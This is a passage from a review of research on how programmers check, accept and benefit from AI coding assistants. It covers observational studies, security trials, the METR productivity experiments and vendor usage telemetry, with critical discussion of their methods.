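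Immediately afterwards, participants watched their own recordings. The software had split these into segments whenever a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one, and participants chose one label per segment, producing 3,137 labels in total. Self-labelling is useful because only the participant knows whether a pause was spent reading the suggestion or thinking about something else, but two people may use the same label differently.

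Five of the twelve labels describe activities specific to Copilot: thinking about or verifying a suggestion, deferring thought about it, waiting for one, writing a prompt, and editing the last accepted suggestion. The other seven are writing new code, thinking about what to write, editing one's own code, debugging or testing, writing documentation, looking up documentation, and not thinking about the code.

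Programmers spent the most time verifying suggestions, at 22.4% of the average session. They spent about 14% writing new code, the second-largest share, and 4.2% waiting for suggestions. The figures that later papers quote from this study range from about a fifth to over half of session time, because the papers add up different activities.

| Share of session | Activities included |
|---|---|
| 22.4% | Verifying suggestions |
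| 34.3% | Verifying and editing suggestions |
| 38.0% | Verifying suggestions, debugging or testing, and editing written code |
| 51.5% | All five activities specific to Copilot |

The 38.0% comes from a later eye-tracking paper, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The other three figures are in the original. Subtracting the smaller totals leaves about 12% for editing suggestions and 13% for writing prompts and deferring thought. Roughly a third of the 51.5% therefore went on prompting, deferring and waiting, so it is a mistake to describe the whole figure as time spent evaluating and editing suggestions.

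These figures don't measure how much time Copilot added, because Mozannar and colleagues had no sessions without it, and people who write code by hand also spend time thinking and correcting. The 22.4% probably understates the time spent checking suggestions. Under the instructions, segments in which a participant read a suggestion and then typed were to be labeled as typing, so the reading wasn't counted as checking. Running accepted code to see whether it worked counted as debugging or testing. Time spent on the five Copilot activities also varied widely between participants. All of them spent more than 21% of the session on these activities, and half spent more than 47%.

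Participants sometimes accepted code without properly checking it, intending to return to it later. Acceptance records don't show this, but the label for deferred thought does. Some participants wanted to see the code with normal syntax colouring instead of in grey. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and couldn't judge a line that called a method Copilot had not yet written. Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

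In about half of the cases where programmers deferred checking a suggestion, they checked it immediately after accepting it. Including the checks made after acceptance raised the average time spent verifying a deferred suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15. A vendor that measures only the time between display and acceptance would therefore miss most of this effort, and would count some code as accepted before the developer had decided to keep it.

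The recordings also revealed badly timed suggestions. Copilot displayed 234 suggestions while participants were still writing a prompt, and they accepted only 10.7% of these, compared with 34% of suggestions overall. Even so, 81% of the 59 attempts at prompting ended with an accepted suggestion, often after the participant had reworded the request.

### Watching people read and repair generated code

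Tang and colleagues used an eye tracker to study more closely how programmers check generated code. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three small Java projects: a path-finding algorithm, a calculator and a zoo management system. The researchers had written prompts that led Copilot to produce faulty code, with 12 bugs in all. One bug was that the code for creating a lion tried to set its feathers. Participants had to validate and repair the code, and could use Copilot to do so. Software recorded which words they looked at and what they did in the IDE.

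Participants looked back and forth between the code and the comments used as prompts, apparently to compare their request with what Copilot had written. They preferred to test the code by running it, often with extra print statements, rather than stepping through it in a debugger. When a block had too many faults, some deleted it and wrote their own. One participant, who had spent a long time working out the details of code for a fairly simple task, said they might write their own from the start next time. An editor that only makes small corrections easy would not help much with a block that has so many faults.

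The paper presents some of these habits as particular to AI-written code, but all the code participants had to repair came from Copilot, so there was no human-written code for comparison. People might also look back and forth between code and comments when a colleague wrote both.

In the one proper comparison, the researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the uninformed group, and also reported more effort and spent longer with their eyes fixed on the text. A label may therefore make people check harder, though the groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

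The evidence on what the informed group did differently is weaker. Tang and colleagues conclude that these participants paid relatively more attention to the prompts, but the ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group, which suggests the opposite. The difference was also not significant at the 5% level.

Even the informed participants left about 40% of the bugs unfixed in code they had been told to repair. Some of this was due to the time limit, but it suggests that knowing a suggestion needs work is not enough to fix it.

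### Moving between chat and editor

With chat, developers also have to get information into the conversation and code back out of it. Richards, Alves de Oliveira and colleagues observed this in spring 2025 with 18 professionals and nine students, who spent up to 40 minutes changing a to-do list application with Copilot's chat panel (*No Two Developers Think Alike*, 2026).

The researchers coded each prompt by its purpose, the context supplied and what the participant did with the answer, then used a statistical method to find combinations that tended to occur together. They found five modes, of which the most common was the "deputy", where Copilot helped participants work towards a solution in steps. As a "navigator", it helped them find the right place in the code, and as an "autopilot", it received the whole task at once. As a "technician", it carried out small, specific instructions, and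 as a "scholar", it explained code or supplied facts. More experienced programmers tended to use it more as a technician and less as a navigator, autopilot or deputy. These correlations come from 27 people, and the researchers did not correct for testing many correlations.

Copilot's answers appeared in the panel, so participants had to move the code into their files. They could press a button that opened a diff, but many copied pieces by hand or retyped them. Those who worked more in technician mode reported more physical effort.

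Some participants pasted code that Copilot could already read from the open file. Others needed an answer based on the whole project but asked for it in ordinary words ("find in my files") instead of using the command that attached the project, and they usually got an answer that ignored their code. When they were working step by step, they often noticed and asked again. Missing project context is probably a less common problem now because newer agents search the project themselves.

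For *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students write, debug and refactor Java code in mid-2025, with completion, chat and agent mode all available. The researchers identified information overload from long chat replies, and some participants wanted shorter ones.

Kerr and colleagues mainly examined whether Copilot suits some ways of thinking better than others, such as skimming and experimenting or reading everything before acting. They found five areas where it may not serve everyone equally: how it explains suggestions, how it supports checking, how it supports learning, how easily people find its features, and how far it takes over the problem-solving. One remark from the sessions shows how people settle for partial certainty: "I'm about 70% confident in this. I'm going to keep the changes."

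### Intentions, actions, tools and emotions

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 developers label each stretch of their recordings with an intention (such as resolving an error), an action (such as running the code), a supporting tool, and an emotion on a seven-point scale. They did this because a single label such as "debugging" leaves out what the programmer wanted, which tool they used and how they felt. The final scheme has 12 intentions, 16 actions and eight tool categories.

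Participants had 25 minutes either to automate some work through GitHub's API in Python or to build and query a database in Java. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant. The other 14, who seldom or never programmed with AI, worked without it. Most of the AI group chose ChatGPT, and only 12 used Copilot in the IDE, so the study is partly about using an assistant outside the editor.

The AI group labelled about 10 percentage points more of their intervals as running code and about 15 points fewer as reading and comprehension. They often pasted in generated code, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work. This looks different from the line-by-line reading that Barke and colleagues saw during exploration. But the reading label also covered instructions and documentation, so the AI group may have read less of those without reading less of the generated code. They also used search engines much less.

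In one study, participants could run their code and still get the tasks wrong. In the AI group, 32 of 62 participants completed every step, but only ten got every step correct. Nobody in the other group completed every step. The researchers assigned people to groups according to their past use of AI, so the groups may have differed in skill or attitude. It's therefore impossible to tell from the study how much AI itself helped.

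The emotion labels were more positive in the AI group, but 14 follow-up interviews revealed some discomfort. One participant felt guilty about finishing without having learned anything. They also believed that "ChatGPT is always right" and that a wrong output must be due to their prompt. When generated code failed, another participant spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. Developers who blame themselves for a tool's errors have little chance to learn how far to trust it.

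Wu and colleagues found that developers were most willing to accept AI suggestions on tasks they knew very well or not at all. They were more sceptical on tasks they had encountered before but could not do fluently, such as connecting to a database. One participant got the correct link from ChatGPT but still searched for it on Google.

The researchers contrast this with earlier work by Adam Brown and colleagues, in which trust depended on the quality of the suggestion and its context. Both accounts could be right, because familiarity affects how well a developer can judge quality. Someone who knows the task can recognise a good suggestion quickly, as in acceleration. Someone who partly knows it may have doubts but need a second source to settle them. Someone new to it may accept a suggestion because they have nothing to compare it with. If this explanation is correct, accepting suggestions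 readily is much riskier for developers who don't know the task. Wu and colleagues did not test it, however, and their own finding rests on observations from short sessions and a few interviews.

### Short tasks, watched participants and older tools

A study of 20 to 30 participants can show that people put off checking the assistant's output or lose their train of thought, but it gives little indication of how common this is among working developers. Much of the evidence also comes from students, and even the largest of these studies recruited most of its participants from university classes.

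The researchers set the tasks, which lasted less than an hour. Participants didn't know the code as well as they would know their own project, and nobody had to maintain the result. A missed error would have had almost no later consequences for them, so they had less reason to check than a developer whose code will reach customers. Sergeyuk and colleagues found a lack of long-term studies, so there is little evidence on how these habits change over months of use.

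Being watched may have the opposite effect. People who have to explain each decision aloud are probably more careful than usual, and some may use the assistant less. In a trial run, one of Kerr and colleagues' participants was unsure how much they were "allowed" to use Copilot, so the researchers changed their instructions. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The most detailed observations of code completion concern tools from 2022. Even the study Tang and colleagues published in 2024 shows sample log entries from September and November 2022. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of real chat sessions in IDEs, notes that studies from this early period mostly covered short suggestions in a single file, with little of the extended back-and-forth that later assistants allow. Supervising an agent is a different activity, which researchers have studied separately.

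Better models make some of the observed errors rarer, and newer interfaces remove some of the reasons programmers put off checking suggestions, for instance by showing next-edit suggestions as coloured diffs. The difficulty of debugging code they did not write seems less likely to go away, and may well grow as assistants write more code at once.

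## Controlled experiments on results, beliefs and over-reliance

Controlled experiments compare how programmers perform with and without an assistant, which researchers cannot do just by watching people use one. They randomly assign who gets the tool, or which tasks people do with it, so that other differences tend to even out. Some also ask participants how much the tool helped or how good their code is, so that researchers can check whether these beliefs match the results.

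### Early trials of speed and preference

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 participants, all but one of them students, two Python tasks each, with 20 minutes for each task. Participants did one task with Copilot and the other with IntelliSense, VS Code's ordinary completion, which suggested a single token at a time. The tasks came from a set of three: editing a data file, extracting the links from a web page and plotting a graph.

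Afterwards, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 found it more helpful. But they failed five tasks with Copilot and only two with IntelliSense. Tasks took about a minute less on average with Copilot (9:18 minutes against 10:23). Neither difference was statistically significant, and a study this small could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code that participants then spent a long time debugging.

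Participants may have had good reason to prefer Copilot, since they liked having a starting point and searching the web less, benefits that completion times don't measure. They also distinguished between liking the tool and trusting its output, as only ten felt more confident in Copilot's code than in IntelliSense's. Seven said that Copilot could save time, but the experiment provides little evidence for this.

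In other trials, developers did work faster with AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that three AI features reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Writing an HTTP server is a common exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the 55.8% figure may be a poor guide to work on an existing product.

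### Confidence in insecure code

Security is a good test of over-reliance because insecure code often works until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 47 people, most of them undergraduates, to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model (33 people) or without one (14 people). The assisted group queried the model in a separate panel and copied its answers across. Both groups could search the web. On four of the five tasks analysed, the assisted group wrote fully secure solutions less often than the unassisted group.

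| Task | Fully secure with AI | Fully secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, the assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Participants who wrote insecure encryption code rated their agreement that they had solved the task securely at an average of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. One participant received code that encrypted a message correctly but left out the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant took the omission to mean that no tag was needed. Another submitted a signing function after it passed tests the participant had written, but the tests checked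 only whether the function worked.

The evidence for the drop in security is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with AI, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). For the database task, they report in the text that 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, against 36% of the AI group, and that the difference was significant. However, their table gives the control figure as 21%, and with only 14 people in that group, the difference between 21% and 36% would not be significant.

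Participants who wrote secure solutions tended to trust the assistant less. On the folder task, their average trust was 1.5, compared with 4.0 among those who wrote insecure solutions. Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or people who already knew about security may have been warier and better at the task. Only about four assisted participants solved that task securely, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

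Experiments with other tasks had less alarming results. A few months earlier, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students up to two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, with or without Codex completions. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group, and 63% of the bugs in its code came from the students themselves. Perry and colleagues also got mixed results on their one C task, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In a later trial by Asare and colleagues, with 25 students and professionals, Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one.

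*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these trials and recorded speed, errors and awareness of errors together. The researchers hired 44 professional freelance Java developers to do one task with Copilot and another without AI. They randomised which task came with Copilot and in what order, and told participants that security would be assessed as well as function. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other used Google's OAuth service, which lets users allow an application to read their mail without giving it their password.

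Copilot made it much easier to get code working. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 participants with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

Nobody in either condition wrote a fully secure solution. In the connection task, every participant's code failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. Most also allowed outdated encryption standards, 18 with Copilot and 19 without. Across both tasks, participants recognised their code as insecure in only three of 44 cases with Copilot and eight of 44 without. The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments. More participants without Copilot had also failed to get their program working, which may have given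 them another reason to doubt it.

In the study by Perry and colleagues, people seemed more overconfident with AI, whereas in the newer study they were just as badly overconfident without it. That overconfidence is still dangerous, but the assistant didn't cause it. The newer study's tasks may also have been too hard to reveal a difference in overall security, because the assistant can't make the total any worse when every solution fails.

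Participants seldom asked Copilot for help with security. Seven mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording of the task. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing server checks, but did not mention three other flaws in the OAuth code. Asking for a review would have helped many participants, but a clean review would not have proved their code safe. The study used GPT-4o, already an old model when the paper appeared, so the error rates may not apply to current tools.

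### Attitudes during three weeks at work

Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, tracked engineers' opinions of Copilot for three weeks at a large software company in summer 2023, whereas participants in laboratory studies have perhaps an hour to form an opinion of a tool. They randomly assigned engineers who had not used Copilot either to receive access or to keep working without it, and also followed a group of existing users. Participants filled in a short diary each day and answered the same questions about their beliefs before and after the three weeks. The final analysis covers 106 people, about a third of whom were new users.

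The new users' average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and with "AI coding tools are useful" from 2.93 to 3.51. Their agreement that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, a borderline significant change (p = 0.051). Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

The diaries may partly explain why liking could rise without a rise in trust. Engineers enjoyed handing over repetitive code and documentation, and some found even wrong suggestions useful because they prompted a different way of thinking. One engineer had seen Copilot generate a new identifier correctly in a configuration file, but the next time it copied an existing one. The engineer no longer knew whether to trust it and concluded that it wouldn't save much time. An occasional, unpredictable error was enough to undermine the engineer's trust, as the automation research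 would predict.

The researchers did not measure how often Copilot was right for these engineers, so their unchanged trust could have been well calibrated, too high or too low. They also compared beliefs before and after within each group, without testing whether the change was larger in one group than in the other. This can make a change seem to come from using Copilot when it does not. For example, both the new users and the control group became more confident that they had a unique set of technical skills. A company-wide mood or a run of news about AI could also change other answers in both groups.

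Of the engineers' remarks about changes in how they worked, 84% were positive, and saving time was the most common theme. In the company's records, however, access to Copilot had no significant effect on code changes, pull requests or time spent developing. The engineers may still have been right, because the study lasted only three weeks, many had little time to code, and about a quarter of each group did not fully follow their instructions. The study also had almost no chance of detecting an effect on some measures, including code changes.

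### The METR trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that more directly compared developers' beliefs about their speed with their actual speed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

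Each developer first listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, an AI-native IDE, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers finished each task, submitted it for review as usual and reported how long they had spent on it.

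Assigning individual tasks has two advantages over assigning people. Every developer works under both conditions, so a few unusually fast programmers can't all end up on the same side. And since developers described the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't raise the score just by splitting one piece of work into several, as it could in a study that counts pull requests. The effect is

*S* = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

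so a negative value means that developers finished sooner with AI. The estimate was +19%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that happened to allow AI were somewhat harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrects for this.

Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who saw the study's design predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

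The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even at the bottom of the interval they were slightly slower, while on average they believed they had been much faster.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, and seemed to lose more time on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs and often cleaned up those they kept. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older software. The researchers call this analysis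 speculative because the groups they compared were too small for firm conclusions.

Checking probably accounted for only part of the added time. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but this did not make up for the new work.

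The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the common objection that the developers didn't know the tool, although much longer practice could still matter. Another objection is that developers did more with AI than they would have done without it, for example by adding extra tests. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, but the difference was not significant, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

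Objections about who and what the trial included are harder to answer. Developers who depended on AI had a reason not to join a study that would take it away half the time. Participants also chose which tasks to submit, so they could hold back work they didn't want to risk doing without AI. The 16 participants, all experienced maintainers of mature projects, were not typical programmers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may well speed up small new projects or work in unfamiliar code.

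### Measuring newer tools

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The results now leaned towards faster work, but both confidence intervals included zero effect.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
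| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. More developers had become unwilling to work without AI, even for half their tasks, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder still. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is.

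Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks for which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Agents made it hard to measure how long a task took. If an agent works for half an hour while the developer fixes something else, it is unclear how much of that time to count toward the agent's task. METR therefore thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers.

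*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and shows how much the estimated speedup depends on the missing tasks and people. The overall estimate is a speedup of about 6%, but it rises to 20% under assumptions about the missing work that the author deliberately chose to favour AI.

Time savings can also be estimated without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One reason is that people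 give an agent tasks that suit it, including some they would never have spent hours on by hand.

The 19% slowdown was measured in particular developers using tools from early 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of AI today. The follow-up has not produced an equally solid figure for newer tools. It also did not compare developers' beliefs with their completion times again, so it is unclear how much closer beliefs have moved to results.

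### What a gap between belief and result means

To say how much time a tool saved, a developer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. At the slowdown measured in METR's first trial, it would take about 71 minutes with AI. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken about 89 minutes by hand. They may know that they spent 71 minutes and still overestimate how long the task would have taken without AI.

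The developers in the trial could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). But they thought AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down. Some said that using AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time, although the trial did not establish this.

This error weakens any survey that asks developers how much faster they have become. Its size may vary with the person, the task and the tool, so subtracting 40 percentage points from every answer isn't justified. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or they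 may have overcorrected.

The same survey distinguishes speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. Respondents' median self-reported estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the figure for speed. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where METR could inspect the public results, it was confident that the claims were too high.

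A tool can still be useful to developers who are wrong about how much it speeds them up. An average slowdown can include some people and tasks that benefit, and Becker and colleagues estimate that some of their developers did get faster. A tool can also make work less tedious or help people finish something they otherwise couldn't, as Copilot did for many of the developers on the OAuth task. Those developers could reasonably have said that Copilot helped, but they were mostly unaware that their working code was insecure, so asking them would not have revealed the security flaws.

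## Usage records from deployed tools

METR's trials covered 16 developers and then 57. The companies that make code assistants have usage records, known as telemetry, from thousands of developers, because the software logs what people do in it. These records come from ordinary work with no researcher watching, but the developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools.

### What a completion tool records

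In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, GitHub's researchers counted Copilot events for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022. The log recorded each moment when a suggestion might be appropriate, whether one appeared, whether the developer accepted it, and whether the accepted code was still there at several points over the next ten minutes. The researchers called code "mostly unchanged" if the developer had altered less than a third of it.

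| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moment suitable for a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Suggestion displayed | 1,872 |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |
| Completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |

Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. About three quarters of the accepted code was mostly intact ten minutes later, and just under half was unchanged.

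Acceptance rate is a convenient measure because it is available immediately, works for any programming language and doesn't require anyone to check the code for correctness. The GitHub study used a survey to test whether it reflects perceived productivity. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score. Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with this score, the highest of any measure, while the share of accepted suggestions that stayed completely unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with it. The researchers suggest that a rough template can help more than a correct but obvious line.

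A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores, which measure how productive people felt. METR's first trial showed that people's sense of their productivity can differ greatly from how fast they work.

Acceptance also depends on who is programming. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, but the researchers found that the time itself had very little effect. People who did much of their programming at weekends accepted more suggestions in general, while those who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer than usual when they occasionally programmed at weekends. A vendor's acceptance rate could therefore rise simply because its mix of users changed.

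### When a higher acceptance rate is worse

The preference for short suggestions that de Moor and colleagues warn about can leave developers with less help. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions of about 40 characters each, and developers accept 30 of them. The vendor then restricts the tool to safe completions of about ten characters, and developers accept 50 out of 100. The acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but the amount of accepted code has fallen from about 1,200 characters to about 500.

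GitHub's researchers gave a similar warning in the study that made the case for acceptance rate. If a vendor split each suggestion in half and showed the halves one after the other, one acceptance would probably become two, with no benefit to the developer. The researchers recommend using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality.

The acceptance rate and the number of accepted suggestions can move in opposite directions. GitHub's November 2025 next-edit model had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, but it showed so many fewer suggestions that developers must have accepted slightly fewer overall. The new model may still have been an improvement, because developers had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss, but the acceptance rate alone would make the improvement look much larger than it was.

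### How much accepted code survives

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) examines what developers did with suggestions after accepting them. Ansible is a language for automating the setup and maintenance of computer systems. The developer describes a task in words and presses Enter, and Lightspeed suggests code for it, averaging about six lines. The analysis covers 3,910 people who used the service on more than one day between April 2023 and May 2024. They accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 66%.

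| What happened to accepted suggestions | Share |
|---|---|
| Kept without edits | 60.6% |
| Edited, but less than half | 13.9% |
| Half or more rewritten | 6.6% |
| Deleted | 18.2% |

In the remaining 0.7%, the developer made only small edits but replaced the module, the part of the code that determines which action Ansible performs. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "strong acceptance rate", which counts an accepted suggestion only if the developer left the module unchanged and edited less than half of the text. By this measure, the acceptance rate drops from 66% to 49%.

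Even this stricter measure needs careful interpretation. Some people may have accepted suggestions because grey text is hard to read, then deleted them after reading them properly. Mozannar and colleagues saw the same habit in their recordings of Copilot users. The log first records these rejections as acceptances, and they may have taken the developer only a few seconds. Edits don't always mean the code was wrong, either. In about a fifth of the 1,710 accepted suggestions where users changed the module, they shortened its full name, apparently out of preference.

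Lightspeed's acceptance rate looks very high next to the 22% Meta reported for its internal tool and the 25% to 34% Google reported. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the high rate to their model's specialisation in one language. What triggers a suggestion probably matters too, because a Lightspeed user has just described what they want, whereas ordinary completions often appear without a request.

Developers' own estimates of how much generated code they keep are less precise than usage records. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 people at a technology company, many of whom said they kept 25% to 50% of the generated code. In GitHub's records from 2022, about 20% of displayed suggestions were accepted and still mostly intact after ten minutes. The tools and people differ too much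 for the difference in these figures to show that the respondents were wrong.

### Two years of logs from JetBrains IDEs

An assistant could also change how people work between suggestions. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in about 152 million events from 800 users of JetBrains IDEs, recorded between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of the users had used JetBrains AI Assistant, which offers completion and chat, at least once in every month from April to October 2024. The other half never used it during the two years.

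The researchers used one logged action as a proxy for each of five aspects of work and estimated how much its monthly count rose or fell per month. They also asked 62 professional developers who used AI tools how these aspects of their work had changed.

| Aspect | Logged action | Trend per month, AI users | Trend per month, non-users | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% said it rose |
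| Code quality | Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | 48% said it rose, 10% that it fell |
| Editing | Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited more, 6% less |
| Code reuse | Pastes from outside the IDE | +1 | +0.4 | 37% reused more, 19% less |
| Context switching | Returns to the IDE from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched more, 21% less |

By the end of the two years, the average AI user was typing roughly 14,000 more characters a month than at the start, compared with about 1,800 more for the average non-user. AI users' deletions also rose more, by about 17 for every 100 additional characters typed, compared with 10 for non-users.

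Most survey respondents reported higher productivity, but about half saw no change in editing or context switching. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI tools change work in ways developers don't fully notice. This is plausible, because the trend in context switching is an increase of only about seven switches per working day over two years. But the survey respondents were not the developers whose activity was logged, and more of them used ChatGPT than JetBrains AI Assistant, so the comparison can't show that any individual misjudged their own habits.

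Some logged actions are also weak measures of what they are meant to track. An assistant that writes code should reduce developers' typing, so an increase in typing is questionable evidence that it has made them more productive. Developers who start the debugger less often may have fewer faults in their code, or they may be looking for faults another way, such as with print statements.

The larger problem is that developers chose whether to use the assistant. AI users were already more active in the IDE. The statistical model allows for different starting levels, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other reasons why one group's activity grew faster. For example, a developer who takes on a large new project may type more and start using an assistant, both because of the project.

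The selection rule could create part of the difference by itself. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, whereas non-users needed only some activity in October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers counted months without activity as zero, so a non-user who stopped programming for the summer of 2024 would pull that group's trend down, while an AI user who did the same would not have qualified for the study. Some "non-users" may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT. The researchers therefore describe the differences between the groups as associations, not effects of AI.

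### Which suggestions developers accept

In an earlier study at Google, *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) tried to measure trust from logs. They first interviewed 12 developers, who said their trust depended on the suggestion, their own ability to evaluate it, and the task. The researchers then analysed a million multi-line suggestions shown to 59,000 developers, treating acceptance as a sign of trust.

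The study reports its results as changes in the odds that a developer accepts a suggestion. An acceptance rate of 25%, for example, means odds of one to three. Suggestions that the model scored one standard deviation higher had 23% higher odds of acceptance, which would raise a 25% rate to about 29%. The odds were 31% higher for developers whom Google had certified in its style rules for the language, which would raise a 25% rate to about 30%. In test files the odds were 21% lower, which would reduce a 25% rate to about 21%. Developers also accepted medium-length suggestions more often than short or long ones. Even when the model's confidence was extremely high, they accepted only about half of its suggestions.

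The logs did not support everything the interviewees had said. Developers considered familiarity with the tool very important, but having seen many more suggestions improved the odds by only about 2%. They also said they trusted AI less with critical work, yet a task's official priority made no significant difference. Brown and colleagues point out that priority may be a poor measure of how critical a task is, since a top-priority feature may have no urgent deadline.

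These results probably do not reflect trust. The certified developers may have recognised good code faster. Since Google trained the model on code that probably followed its style rules, the suggestions may also have looked more like what these developers would have written themselves. Someone writing a test may reject a suggestion because they already know exactly what they want to write, without thinking less of the tool. The researchers acknowledge that acceptance is an incomplete measure of trust and that they did not check whether accepted code was kept.

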